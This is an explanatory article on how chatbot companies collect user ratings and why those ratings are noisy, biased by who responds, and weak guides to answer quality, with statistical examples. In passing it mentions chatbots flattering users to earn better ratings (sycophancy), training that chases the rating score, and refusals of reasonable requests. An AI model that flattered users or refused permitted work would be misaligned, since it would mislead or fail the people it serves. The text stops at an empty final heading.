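# Why live user ratings of deployed chatbots can mislead, and what automatic metrics reveal

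## How do users rate a deployed chatbot, and what is a rating meant to measure?

A chatbot is a computer program that answers people in ordinary language. Most chatbots now run on a large language model (LLM), a system that has learned from very large amounts of text to reply to whatever a person types. Once a company opens a chatbot to the public, its staff can read only a small fraction of the conversations, so it needs another way to find out how well the chatbot works. It can ask users for a rating, an explicit judgment of a conversation or an answer, such as stars or a thumbs up or down. It can also use software to compute scores from the stored conversations without asking anyone.

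User ratings are appealing because they cost almost nothing to collect and come from the person who asked the question. How far a company can rely on them depends a good deal on how it asks for them and what it infers from a user's satisfaction.

### How companies ask

Chatbots usually ask users for a star rating after a conversation or task ends. In the Alexa Prize, a competition in which Amazon let university teams' bots chat with its customers, users gave one to five stars for how they felt about speaking with the same bot again (Venkatesh, Khatri and colleagues, *On Evaluating and Comparing Open Domain Dialog Systems*, 2018). OpenHands, a coding agent, meaning a chatbot that writes and runs code itself, invites users to rate its performance out of five after it stops working on a command. Chen, Malhotra and colleagues, who describe this process in *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*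 (2025), average the ratings when a session has more than one. Both systems use five stars, but Amazon asked how users felt about talking to the bot again, while OpenHands asks about the work just done. The answers can differ, because a person may enjoy a bot that performs badly or avoid a competent one that is tedious.

Some companies ask a plainer question. Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, followed a small sample of its answers with "Did I answer your question?" *Large-scale Hybrid Approach for Predicting User Satisfaction with Conversational Agents* (Park, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) used only the replies that amounted to a yes or a no. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, asks users in a short survey how Claude is doing in the current session. According to Anthropic's *Data usage* page, the company keeps the rating but none of the conversation, unless the user agrees to a separate request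 to share the transcript.

Users can rate each of a chatbot's answers by pressing a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button beside it. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, documented how ChatGPT's buttons worked in May 2023. Pressing one opened a comment box, and users who asked for a new answer could rate it as better than the old one, worse or the same. Cooper and Zafiroglu argue that this design encourages quick, individual verdicts on performance and discourages discussion among users. Most answers get no rating. In *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), a study of the coding assistant Cider Chat, users rated about 0.6% of turns with a thumb.

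A side-by-side choice replaces the score with a comparison: the user types one request, two answers appear, and the user picks one. Google occasionally does this in AI Studio, its site for developers, to learn which answers people find most helpful, according to Google's *Feedback policies*. On the public website Arena, such contests are the main business. Two unnamed models answer, the visitor votes, and only then do the names appear. Arena's *FAQ* explains that the votes feed a Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for turning many pairwise contests into a ranking. It gives each chatbot a strength *s* and sets the chance that A beats B at

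$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

Two chatbots of equal strength each have a 50% predicted chance of being preferred, and a lead of one unit raises that chance to about 73%. The formula uses only the difference in strength, so adding the same amount to every chatbot's strength would not change any prediction. Such a ranking can show that people prefer A to B, but not whether either is good. In *Stupid Feature*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user complained that ChatGPT had several times asked them to choose between two wrong answers.

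### Live comparisons of two versions

In an A/B test, a company randomly assigns real users to version A or version B of its chatbot and, after a fixed period, compares the groups on measures such as star ratings, thumbs up or down, or time spent. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a difference comes from either the version or chance. A statistical test estimates how likely chance alone would be to produce a difference at least that large.

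*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes in unusual detail how Meta tests new models for its chatbots with invented personalities on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta typically sends 10% of traffic to the new model and 10% to the current one for a week. It mainly measures how regularly people use the chatbot and, among those who use it, how much, rather than how they rate it. Such behaviour is a form of implicit feedback, which means signs of satisfaction or trouble in what users do or write next. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes tests on a small number of ChatGPT users that combine thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns.

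Chen and colleagues randomised conversations instead of people, so one developer could use both versions of OpenHands on different days. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) chooses its target metrics before each experiment, which removes the temptation to search afterwards for one that happened to rise. However, it does not correct its significance tests for the number of metrics examined. At the usual 5% threshold, a change that affects none of twenty metrics will still appear to affect one of them on average.

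Randomisation makes the users of each version alike, but the users who choose to rate can still differ. Suppose version B prompts contented users to rate more often. The positivity rate, which is thumbs-up as a share of all thumbs given, will rise for B even if no more of its users are content.

### What companies do with the verdicts

The simplest use of ratings is to watch the average from week to week for a sudden fall. The Claude Code survey suits this purpose and little else, since Anthropic calls it a "simple product satisfaction metric" and rules out using it for training. Companies also use A/B tests and side-by-side votes to choose which version to launch. Arena lets developers enter unreleased models under code names, so public votes can influence which variant they release.

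When a user gives a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, the company often collects the conversation along with the rating, because someone has to read it to find out what went wrong. When a user rates a response on one of Anthropic's business products, Anthropic stores the whole related conversation for up to five years and may use it to analyse how effective the service is, study user behaviour and train models, according to its *Is my data used for model training?* According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation after a user rates a response, even if the user has opted out of training in general.

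User ratings can also be used to train the chatbot. Nie and colleagues trained a model on past reactions to predict how likely a user is to give a particular answer a thumbs-up. For each of many real prompts, their system then wrote several candidate answers, scored them, and kept the best one as a training example if its score was above a threshold. They used predicted thumbs-up as one of the signals for this selection, but relied mainly on the preferences of trained annotators because they found that users' live reactions stayed noisy even after heavy filtering.

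### Pleasure, success and quality

All these uses assume that a high rating means a good response, but users can also rate a wrong answer highly, as an invented example shows. On the evening her tax return is due, a freelance translator asks a chatbot whether she may deduct the full price of a laptop that she also uses privately, and where to enter it on the return. The chatbot replies at once, warmly and confidently, that she may deduct all of it, although her country's rules allow only the share that reflects business use. It then guides her through the form, and she files with an hour to spare and presses thumbs-up.

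The user is fully satisfied, but she only partly succeeded at her task, because she filed her tax return on time but incorrectly. A tax adviser who read the transcript would fail the answer. Her thumbs-up accurately reflects her satisfaction, which is all she can report when she gives it.

No one is best placed to judge all three. Park and colleagues argue that users know best whether they got what they wanted, while annotators reading the log afterwards have to guess at part of the user's goal. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) mentions a user who asks for a pasta recipe and later complains that it should have been vegan. The complaint is sincere, but a reviewer would find nothing wrong with the recipe as an answer to the original request. For some tasks, later events are better evidence of success than anyone's opinion.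 Park and colleagues suggest that a ticket-booking service could count a confirmed booking as a success if the customer does not cancel within about five minutes.

Reviewed quality depends on the reviewer's criteria. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) lists six for the British government's chatbot, which answers questions about public services. Two of them are whether an answer keeps strictly to the official guidance that the system retrieved and whether it contains every necessary detail. A user who does not already know the guidance can hardly judge either.

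The same service improved much more in measured accuracy than in perceived usefulness. In a follow-up survey, 73% of users found the chatbot useful and 64% were satisfied, according to the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). Nearly 70% had found the 2023 prototype useful. Subject experts and automated tools together put the accuracy of the chatbot's answers at 90%, up from 76% at the earliest benchmark. The usefulness figures are only loosely comparable, because the pilots involved different groups of users and the later one analysed only 45 survey responses, but they give no reason to expect opinion to follow accuracy closely. Speed also seems to matter, since satisfaction rose when the researchers simulated faster answers.

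### Noise, bias and where they enter

Errors in ratings come in two kinds. Noise varies at random from one rating to the next and shrinks as a company averages more of them. Bias pushes ratings in one direction and stays however many there are. If *Q* is the quality of a conversation on the rating scale, then a rating *R* is

$$R = Q + b + e$$

where *b* is the bias and *e* is random error with an average of zero and a typical size σ. For the average of *n* independent ratings, the typical total error is $\sqrt{b^2 + \sigma^2/n}$. Take a σ of 1.2 stars and a bias of 0.4 stars, both invented. A single rating is then off by about 1.26 stars and an average of a hundred by 0.42. Ten thousand ratings bring the error down only to 0.40. In the GOV.UK survey noise alone is considerable: with 45 responses, a result of 73% has a margin of about 13 percentage points either way.

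Whether a rating is biased depends on what the company wants to measure. The translator's thumbs-up accurately measures pleasure but is badly biased as a measure of quality. How much harm a bias does also depends on how the ratings are used. A steady bias is tolerable for tracking changes over time, because an average that is always 0.4 too high still rises and falls at the right times. Choosing between versions A and B requires the bias to be equal for both, since the difference between their averages is $(Q_B - Q_A) + (b_B - b_A)$ plus noise. If B flatters its users more than A does, B can get the higher average without giving better answers. Someone looking for bad conversations has to rely on single ratings, which are noisier than averages. Training is the use most vulnerable to bias, because it pushes the model towards whatever raises the score, whether or not the answers improve.

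Both kinds of error can enter at any point between the conversation and the rating shown on a dashboard. The subject and difficulty of the conversations depend on who uses the chatbot that day. For example, a school holiday can change the audience and lower the rating by half a star. Each user then forms an opinion based on what they can check, and tone, speed and mood also influence that opinion.

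Next, the user decides whether to rate. In OpenHands, users rated only about 5% of interactions. One ChatGPT user, in the forum post *Give users an option to opt out of response selection*, reports deleting the chat whenever a side-by-side choice appears. Some users never get the chance to rate. Park and colleagues point out that Alexa could not ask for a rating from people who interrupted it and ended the conversation, and that these people were disproportionately dissatisfied. When rated conversations differ from unrated ones in this way, the resulting bias is called a selection effect. Last, the user picks a score, and one person may give four stars to a conversation that another would give three.

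### Scores that need no user

An automatic metric is any score that software computes from the conversation log without asking the user. Some are simple rules. Nie and colleagues, for instance, have each new model answer sampled prompts, then measure the average length of its answers and the share that repeat a stock template.

Other properties require some understanding of the text. To measure these, many companies now use an LLM judge, a language model prompted to grade or classify a conversation against written criteria. Nie and colleagues use one to detect a preachy tone and refusals of reasonable requests. A judge can also compare answers. Don-Yehiya and colleagues gave theirs a request and two responses in random order and had it return a winner or a tie.

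Both kinds of metric can cover every conversation, including the great majority that nobody rates, so missing ratings do not distort them. However, they have errors of their own. In the translator's case, a word count would not reveal any problem. An LLM judge might catch the mistake about the laptop if it applied the right country's tax rules, but the transcript would not show whether she later filed the return.

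## How much does one rating say about the conversation it belongs to?

A single user rating is a weak guide to how a conversation went. The number of stars depends partly on the conversation, but more on the user and on chance. Researchers first measured this problem closely in the Alexa Prize, whose bots were far clumsier than today's chatbots. Studies from 2026 still find that people disagree widely when they judge the same chatbot answers.

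### Nearly half of the users gave five stars

Liang, Zou and Yu (2020), in *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings*, analysed conversations between Amazon's customers and Gunrock, the bot that won the 2018 competition. At the end of each conversation, the user rated it from one to five stars, as was usual in the competition. They kept 3,608 conversations about films, each ten turns long, so the bot, topic and length were the same and only subtler differences in quality remained.

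| Stars | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 386 | 404 | 566 | 664 | 1,588 |
| Share | 10.7% | 11.2% | 15.7% | 18.4% | 44.0% |

Researchers who study online reviews call such a distribution J-shaped, because it rises steeply at the positive end, and they have found it on Amazon, Airbnb and Yelp. The average here is 3.7 stars, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1.4. Because so many scores are at the maximum, it is hard to tell a good conversation from an excellent one from the ratings. Amazon's researchers noticed that users who gave several conversations the same score still had a clear order of preference among them.

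Liang and colleagues had an expert rate 50 randomly chosen conversations that users had given five stars, and the expert gave 27 of them four stars or fewer. In one five-star conversation they print, the bot fails to recognise Harry Potter, changes the subject to superheroes and then fails to catch the user's next answer. The user's last words are "stop i gotta go". The transcript doesn't show whether the user enjoyed the conversation or said "five" to get away.

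The count of 27 is weaker evidence than it looks, because an expert with a stricter standard than the average user would mark down many fives even if the two agreed on which conversations were better. Four stars is also still a good rating. Comparing conversations in pairs avoids the problem of differing standards. Two researchers with experience of conversational systems read about 400 pairs and judged which conversation would have made them, as the user, more likely to come back. Their agreement was high, with a kappa of 0.83, where zero means agreement no better than chance and one means perfect agreement. They dropped the pairs they could not decide on.

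In about a third of the remaining pairs, the users' ratings pointed the other way. The disagreement shrank as the gap between the two ratings grew:

| Gap between the two users' ratings | 1 star | 2 stars | 3 stars | 4 stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs the experts ordered the other way | 45.0% | 38.3% | 22.0% | 15.7% |

A one-star difference between two users' ratings is little better than a coin toss at predicting which conversation the experts preferred. Even when one user gave five stars and the other gave one, the experts preferred the one-star conversation about one time in six.

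These percentages allow a rough estimate of how much a single rating is worth. Reliability is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the things rated, which here are conversations. Suppose that quality and noise both follow a bell curve, and that the experts are always right. If the ratings have standard deviation σ and reliability *r*, two ratings that lie *d* stars apart put the conversations in the wrong order with probability

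$$P(\text{wrong order}) = \Phi\left(-\frac{d}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{r}{2(1-r)}}\right)$$

where Φ gives the area under the standard bell curve to the left of a value. With σ at 1.4 and *r* at 0.2, the formula predicts errors of 40%, 31%, 22% and 16% for gaps of one to four stars, which is close to the observed pattern. About a fifth of the variation would then reflect the conversation. The estimate is crude, because scores pile up at five and because any mistakes by the experts count against the users. Still, it gives an idea of what to make of an individual score. If reliability is 0.2, a one-star and a five-star conversation differ in quality by only 0.8 stars on average, since four-fifths of the gap between them is noise.

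### Repairing the ratings

Noise this large also makes ratings poor training data. Liang and colleagues wanted a model that could pick the better of two conversations. They started from BERT, an earlier language model that turns text into numbers for other software to use. When they trained the model to predict the raw ratings and then compared its predictions, it agreed with the experts on only 58% to 64% of pairs, depending on the method. Training it directly on pairs, with the higher-rated conversation labelled as better, raised agreement to 73%.

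CMADE (Comparison Model for Automatic Dialog Evaluation) is meant to correct for unreliable ratings, and it has three stages. The first does not use the ratings. Software makes two damaged copies of every real conversation, one with a user remark replaced by a random one and the other with a bot remark replaced the same way. The model learns to tell the original from the copies. In doing so, it learns to represent each conversation as a list of numbers, with similar lists for conversations that flow alike.

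The second stage replaces each conversation's rating with the average rating of its 50 nearest neighbours, on the assumption that conversations that flow similarly give users a similar experience. If a generous user gives a five to a conversation whose neighbours average 2.8, its score becomes 2.8. If the errors in the 50 neighbours' ratings are independent, averaging cuts their typical size by a factof about seven, the square root of 50. The model then trains on pairs of conversations, with each pair ordered by these smoothed scores.

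The third stage removes training examples that do harm. It uses the Shapley value, an idea from game theory for dividing a team's winnings fairly among the players. Here the players are the training conversations and the winnings are how well the model does on 200 pairs that the experts have judged. The value of conversation *i* is

$$s_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{S}\frac{v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)}{\binom{N-1}{|S|}}$$

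where *N* is the number of training conversations, *S* runs over every group of them that leaves out *i*, and *v*(*S*) is the model's performance after training on that group. In words, it is the average improvement from adding the conversation to a group. Trying every group is impossible with thousands of conversations, so Liang and colleagues substituted a simple predictor that averages the ratings of nearest neighbours. An exact shortcut exists for that predictor, and the calculation takes less than five seconds. They then discarded the conversations with negative values, the Harry Potter one among them, and trained the model further on the original ratings of the rest.

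CMADE agreed with the experts on 89.2% of 203 new pairs, with a margin of error of about four percentage points. Agreement fell to 76.4% without the first stage, 78.8% without the second and 83.7% without the third. Simply adding the 200 expert-judged pairs to the training data gave only 74.9%, so a small amount of expert work helped far more as a filter for users' ratings than as extra examples.

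The result shows that noisy ratings hold usable information once thousands of them are pooled. However, the third stage treats a rating as noise when it lowers agreement with the experts, so it may discard the rating of a user who enjoyed a conversation the experts found dull. The 89.2% therefore measures how well CMADE predicts two researchers' choices, and how well it reflects users' experience depends on whether those researchers judged that experience correctly.

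### Is an outside expert the right yardstick?

An expert who reads a transcript did not hear the voice or wait through the pauses, and has to guess what the user wanted. Finch, Finch and Choi (2023), in *Exploring the Impact of Human Evaluator Group on Chat-Oriented Dialogue Evaluation*, tested how much this matters. Students held 400 conversations with four bots and rated each conversation from one to five. Three groups of outsiders (other students, paid crowd workers and chatbot developers) then rated many of the same conversations from the transcripts. Finch and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is zero when raters agree only as often as expected by chance and one when they agree perfectly.

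On overall quality, agreement between the students who had chatted and the outsiders ranged from 0.23 for crowd workers to 0.34 for developers. That is low, but outsiders did not always agree much better with each other. Agreement between two crowd workers reading the same transcript was only 0.29, and between two outside students it was 0.46. So some of the disagreement comes from the difference between taking part in a conversation and reading it, and much of the rest arises between any two people. The developers agreed among themselves at 0.61, but that figure is based on only three developers and 25 conversations. *Towards Unified Dialogue System Evaluation* also reports low agreement between experts and users in a 2020 case study of 100 rated Alexa Prize conversations.

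The kappa of 0.83 between Liang and colleagues' two researchers looks exceptional. *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026) asked crowdworkers a similar question, which of two systems the user would find more satisfying. Two people judged each of 175 pairs and agreed 47.4% of the time, with a kappa of 0.19. Excluding ties raised agreement only to 65.1%. The leading researcher in the earlier study had spent more than a year on an Alexa Prize team with a special interest in ratings, and the two researchers may well have applied the same standard, which would make them agree with each other but not necessarily be right about the user.

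Raters can agree because they share an influence. Santhanam, Karduni and Shaikh (2020), in *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents*, asked 77 crowd workers to score chatbot replies on an open-ended scale. Some of them first saw a model reply with a score of 100. Those workers gave scores closer to 100 and generally agreed with each other more than the others did. They may have agreed more because they had all seen that score, not because they judged the replies better.

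Experts also disagree. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated a chatbot's answers about mental health, and a single expert's rating had a reliability of just 0.27. They disagreed most about the highest-stakes answers. The study attributes the disagreement to different schools of clinical thinking, so their average score may represent a view that none of the experts holds.

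Experts and users may also judge different things. *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026) examines advice for people harassed or controlled through technology. Participants rated their confidence in the answers and how hard the answers were to follow. These ratings did not differ significantly between answers that experts had labelled perfect and the rest. Experts labelled only 22 answers perfect, so the test could have missed a moderate difference.

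Some of what Liang and colleagues call noise may therefore be users accurately reporting something the experts could not see. Most of it probably is not, because users' ratings also match their own behaviour poorly. *Neural Response Ranking for Social Conversation* (2018) found no correlation between Alexa Prize ratings and the explicit feedback users gave during the conversation. Ratings were also unrelated to the conversation's length, although the competition's stated aim was long and engaging conversations.

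### Why people score similar conversations differently

Users have their own standards for star ratings, so four stars can come from a satisfied user or a dissatisfied one. Choi, Ahmadvand and Agichtein (2019), in *Offline and Online Satisfaction Prediction in Open-Domain Conversational Systems*, studied 5,044 rated conversations with another Alexa Prize bot. Fewer than 1% of users also explained their score in a comment. Choi and colleagues took 20 comments from each star level and asked one person to mark each as satisfied or dissatisfied. That person marked as dissatisfied all the comments with one or two stars, 80% of those with three, 40% of those with four and 15% of those with five. The samples are small, and users who comment may have more to complain about than those who don't.

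Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026) measured such differences more carefully in *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* They collected about five outside ratings for each of 200 conversations in which one person recommended films to another. A single rating had a reliability of 0.30 for satisfaction and only 0.12 for how human the recommender seemed. Averaging five ratings raised the reliability for satisfaction to 0.69. Müller and colleagues attributed much of the disagreement to strict and lenient raters, who often ranked the conversations similarly but used different parts of the scale.

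A company can correct for how generously each user rates by subtracting that user's average rating, but this requires users who have rated many conversations. Live ratings rarely come from such users. About 95% of the conversations that Choi and colleagues studied came from unique users. A company also can't collect five ratings of the same experience, as Müller and colleagues did, because only one person had it.

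Personality explains a little of the variation in ratings. In *Understanding How People Rate Their Conversations*, Papangelis, Chartier and colleagues (2022) had a bot tell users a story about a party and ask them questions about themselves along the way, such as whether they would have checked on a guest who looked sad. Among the 195 users who gave usable answers and a rating, the more agreeable ones gave higher ratings, but agreeableness and extraversion together explained only 4.5% of the variation. Only two of the questions measured agreeableness, so a better test might find a stronger link, but most of the variation must come from elsewhere.

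Serban, Sankar and colleagues (2017), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot*, suggest where. They built MILABOT, a bot for the first Alexa Prize, and tried to predict its ratings from features of the conversation. The predictions were barely better than guessing the average every time. Part of the trouble was a shortage of training data, but they also list reasons why the ratings themselves vary:

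- One misunderstanding at the end can ruin the score of an otherwise excellent conversation.
- Speech recognition errors frustrate people whatever the quality of the replies.
- Children and adults want different things, and several people may be talking to the device at once.
- Some users expect games or quizzes and are disappointed to get conversation.
- The user may simply be in a bad mood.

Serban and colleagues measured only the effect of speech recognition. The speech recognizer's confidence scores correlated only weakly with ratings (0.05 to 0.09), though the researchers considered the effect important relative to the other factors. The remaining causes are plausible explanations from people who had read the logs. Typed conversations avoid misheard words, but the other causes apply equally to a modern chatbot.

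Raters still disagree, even though chatbots have improved. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people independently labelled each chatbot turn. All five agreed on only about a quarter of the turns, and the average kappa was 0.33. The raters were outside annotators, not live users, so the study cannot show how reliable today's thumbs and star ratings are.

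### How many ratings does a fair comparison need?

The number of ratings a company has to average depends on the size of the difference it wants to detect. Suppose a company runs an A/B test and wants to detect a true difference of δ stars between two versions. It accepts a 5% risk of seeing a difference where none exists and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The number of ratings needed for each version is then

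$$n = \frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

where 1.96 and 0.84 are the bell-curve values for those two requirements. A standard deviation of 1.5 stars is realistic, since it is close to the 1.4 in Liang and colleagues' data. To detect a difference of 0.1 stars, the company needs about 3,500 ratings for each version. Half a star takes only about 140, because a difference five times as large needs one twenty-fifth of the ratings. If only 5% of users leave a rating, as in OpenHands, 3,500 ratings require about 70,000 conversations per version.

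With few ratings, the winner of a comparison can change from one test to the next, as happened with MILABOT. In the summer of 2017, Serban and colleagues ran three successive live tests of two ways of choosing the bot's replies, a bold one that favoured specific, interesting replies and a cautious one that preferred safe, generic ones. The bold version won the first test by 3.15 stars to 2.86, lost the second by 2.92 to 3.06 and finished just ahead in the third, 3.06 to 3.03. Only the first difference was statistically significant, and the bold version was the highest rated of six in that test, which makes it more likely that luck raised its score. When the three results are weighted by their precision, the two versions are almost level.

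Serban and colleagues suggest that the audience changed between the tests. The first ran during the school holidays, and by the second, more users may have been adults with higher expectations and less patience for risky replies. They also concede that the tests may have been too small. The last one had about 300 ratings per version. With a standard deviation of 1.5, a test of that size would detect a true difference of 0.1 stars only about 13% of the time.

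### Ranking chatbots and finding failures

Larger differences between chatbots are much easier to establish. Suppose that the true averages of a group of bots have a standard deviation τ of 0.3 stars, and that individual ratings scatter around each bot's average with a standard deviation σ of 1.5. The reliability of an average of *n* ratings, as a way of telling the bots apart, is

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2/n}$$

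| Ratings per bot | 1 | 25 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.98 |

One rating is nearly useless for choosing between these bots, but a thousand ratings for each will put most of them in the right order. *Conversational AI* (2018) reports that Amazon's judges for the Alexa Prize talked to the 15 competing bots without knowing which was which, and that their ranking correlated at 0.93 with the one from customers' average ratings. Finch and colleagues found something similar on a smaller scale. Their groups disagreed about individual conversations, but most saw differences of similar size between the four bots on the five-point scale, though the developers saw larger ones.

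Averaging cannot help identify individual bad conversations, because each conversation has at most one rating from the person who had it. Ten million ratings of other conversations would give a precise average for the bot but leave that one rating as noisy as before. CMADE addresses this by using information from similar conversations, but its result is a prediction from the text rather than the user's own judgment.

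If Choi and colleagues' shares of dissatisfied comments held for all 5,044 conversations, about 56% of the users would have been dissatisfied, and nearly a quarter of those would have given four or five stars. A team that looked for dissatisfied users by reading only the conversations with three stars or fewer would miss them. It would also read some three-star conversations whose users were content.

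Noise also limits how well anyone can check another measure against ratings. If a single rating has a reliability of 0.2, even a perfect measure of quality would correlate with ratings at only about 0.45, the square root of 0.2. *Conversational AI* reports a correlation of 0.352 between actual ratings and those predicted by a model trained on 60,000 conversations. That may be close to the highest correlation such noisy ratings allow, though it is far below the 0.93 for whole bots.

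Averaging also does not remove bias. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) asked 23,404 people in Britain and the United States to chat with two unnamed models at once and choose between them. Across 28 models, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average. Magistral Medium, a model from the French company Mistral, ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one. More votes from young people would make their ranking more precise but would not bring it closer to that of older people.

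The same problem affects a chatbot whose audience changes over time. MILABOT's bold version averaged 3.15 stars in one test and 2.92 in the next, and Serban and colleagues warn against comparing scores across tests for this reason. A randomised test avoids this problem, but it doesn't remove a bias that favours one version, and more ratings make that bias more likely to produce a significant difference. If users give version B an extra 0.1 stars for its friendlier tone when its answers are no better, a test with 3,500 ratings per version will show a significant difference about 80% of the time, and one with 10,000 per version will show it more than 99% of the time.

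## Who leaves a rating, and can statistics correct for those who do not?

Ratings come only from users who choose to leave one, however many a company collects. A company that treats the positivity rate as a measure of quality is assuming that silent users were about as satisfied as those who responded. If satisfied and dissatisfied users respond at different rates, the resulting selection effect can be far larger than the noise. Statistical corrections can remove this effect only if the company has information about the silent users that the ratings do not contain.

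### How a good chatbot can get mostly thumbs down

Suppose that a chatbot has 100,000 conversations and that 80% of them are good. To set aside cases like the translator's, assume that users are satisfied exactly when the conversation was good, and that those who rate do so honestly. If 1% of the satisfied users and 10% of the dissatisfied ones respond, the company receives these ratings:

| | Conversations | Share who rate | Ratings |
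|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied users | 80,000 | 1% | 800 thumbs up |
| Dissatisfied users | 20,000 | 10% | 2,000 thumbs down |

The positivity rate is 800 out of 2,800, or 28.6%. With that many ratings, the margin of error is less than two percentage points, so the figure looks precise even though it is 51 points too low.

The general rule comes from dividing one count by the other. Let *N* be the number of conversations, *q* the share that are good, and $r_s$ and $r_d$ the response rates of satisfied and dissatisfied users. The company then receives $Nqr_s$ thumbs up and $N(1-q)r_d$ thumbs down, and *N* cancels:

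$$\frac{\text{thumbs up}}{\text{thumbs down}} = \frac{q}{1-q}\times\frac{r_s}{r_d}$$

The observed odds of a thumbs-up equal the true odds of a good conversation multiplied by the ratio of satisfied users' response rate to dissatisfied users' response rate. Here the true odds are 4 to 1 and satisfied users respond at one-tenth the rate of dissatisfied users, so the observed odds are 0.4 to 1. The positivity rate equals the true share of good conversations only when both groups respond at the same rate.

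Now suppose a redesigned button doubles the satisfied users' response rate to 2%. The company receives 1,600 thumbs up and still 2,000 thumbs down, so the positivity rate rises to 44.4% with no change in quality. A real improvement could produce the same rate. At the original response rates, a chatbot with 88.9% good conversations would get 889 thumbs up and 1,111 thumbs down.

Thumbs down fall by almost half in one of these cases and stay level in the other, so a company learns more from tracking thumbs up and thumbs down per conversation than from the positivity rate alone. It still can't be certain what changed, because thumbs down also become rarer when unhappy users stop pressing the button. Changes in response rates can also hide a decline in quality. If quality fell from 80% to 66.7% while the satisfied users' response rate doubled, the positivity rate would stay at 28.6%.

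In practice the company knows only the two counts and the number of conversations. At least 800 users were satisfied, because 800 pressed thumbs-up, and at least 2,000 were not. The true quality could therefore be anything from 0.8% to 98%, and for every value in between some pair of response rates fits the counts exactly:

| True quality | Satisfied users who rate | Dissatisfied users who rate |
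|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 100% | 2.0% |
| 28.6% | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| 50% | 1.6% | 4% |
| 80% | 1% | 10% |
| 95% | 0.84% | 40% |
| 98% | 0.82% | 100% |

The extremes are absurd, but 50% and 80% are both believable, and a company would react to them very differently. The company could calculate the true figure if it knew the ratio of the response rates. If dissatisfied users are ten times as likely to respond, multiplying the observed odds of satisfaction, 0.4, by ten gives odds of 4, or 80%. If the company can only estimate the ratio, its answer will also be an estimate. A ratio of five would give 66.7%, and a ratio of twenty would give 88.9%.

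### Ratings that are missing for a reason

Statisticians sort missing data by why they are missing. Ratings are missing completely at random if nothing about the conversation affects whether the user leaves one. They are missing at random if the chance of a rating depends only on things the company can see. For example, programmers might rate more often than other users, but equally often whether or not they are satisfied. Ratings are missing not at random if the chance depends on the opinion the rating would have reported, even among conversations that look alike to the company. The chatbot with 28.6% positivity is an example.

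Researchers who build recommender systems, which suggest songs or films, studied this problem before chatbot companies had it. They often trained and tested their systems as if ratings were missing at random. According to *Response Aware Model-Based Collaborative Filtering* (2012), the data these systems collect can easily violate that assumption.

The best evidence comes from Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2012), in *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption*. In 2006 they asked users of LaunchCast, Yahoo's internet radio service, how their opinion of songs affected how often they rated them. The analysis covers 5,400 users who had already rated at least ten of the songs in the study.

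| Opinion of the song | Hate | Don't like | Neutral | Like | Love |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users who say they rate such songs "very often" | 78% | 64% | 37% | 73% | 94% |

People were most likely to rate songs they felt strongly about, and they were more likely to rate songs they loved than songs they hated. When asked directly, about 65% said their preferences affected whether they rated a song.

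Marlin and colleagues then had each user rate ten songs drawn at random from a list of 1,000. Four- and five-star ratings were many times rarer in this set than among the ratings the same people had left on their own. The difference came from which songs they had rated, not from a change of mood or standards, because people gave much the same score in the roughly 1,700 cases where they rated a song both ways. Part of the difference reflects what they had heard, since LaunchCast users could steer their station towards music they liked. Marlin and colleagues accept that the two distributions alone don't prove that ratings were missing not at random, but they consider the evidence compelling when combined with the survey answers.

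Users choose what to ask a chatbot. Someone who has learned that it is bad at arithmetic may stop giving it sums, and the ratings then barely reflect how well it does arithmetic.

### Few ratings, and fewer on rare topics

Chatbot ratings are much scarcer than song ratings on LaunchCast. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 0.1% of messages from Meta AI, Meta's general chatbot, receive a heart, which users give by pressing and holding a message. That is even lower than Cider Chat's 0.6% rate. Feedback is also scarce in what users write in their follow-up messages in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations.

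At such rates, a large service still gets enough ratings for a precise overall average, but rare topics may have almost none. Suppose that 100 of the 100,000 conversations concern inheritance law, with the same quality and response rates as the rest. On average, the 80 satisfied users will leave 0.8 thumbs up and the 20 dissatisfied users will leave two thumbs down. There is a 45% chance that the topic gets no thumbs up, in which case it either has only thumbs down and looks like a complete failure, or has no ratings. With hearts on 0.1% of messages, a topic with 1,000 messages would receive one heart on average and none more than a third of the time.

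Users have reasons besides laziness for not leaving a rating. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) names four barriers to good feedback: common ground, verifiability, communication and informativeness. The paper found that users gave better feedback when the chatbot's design helped them overcome these barriers. Verifiability is particularly relevant to who leaves a rating, because if users tend not to rate answers they can't check, ratings will be scarcest where people rely on the chatbot most.

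### Who responds

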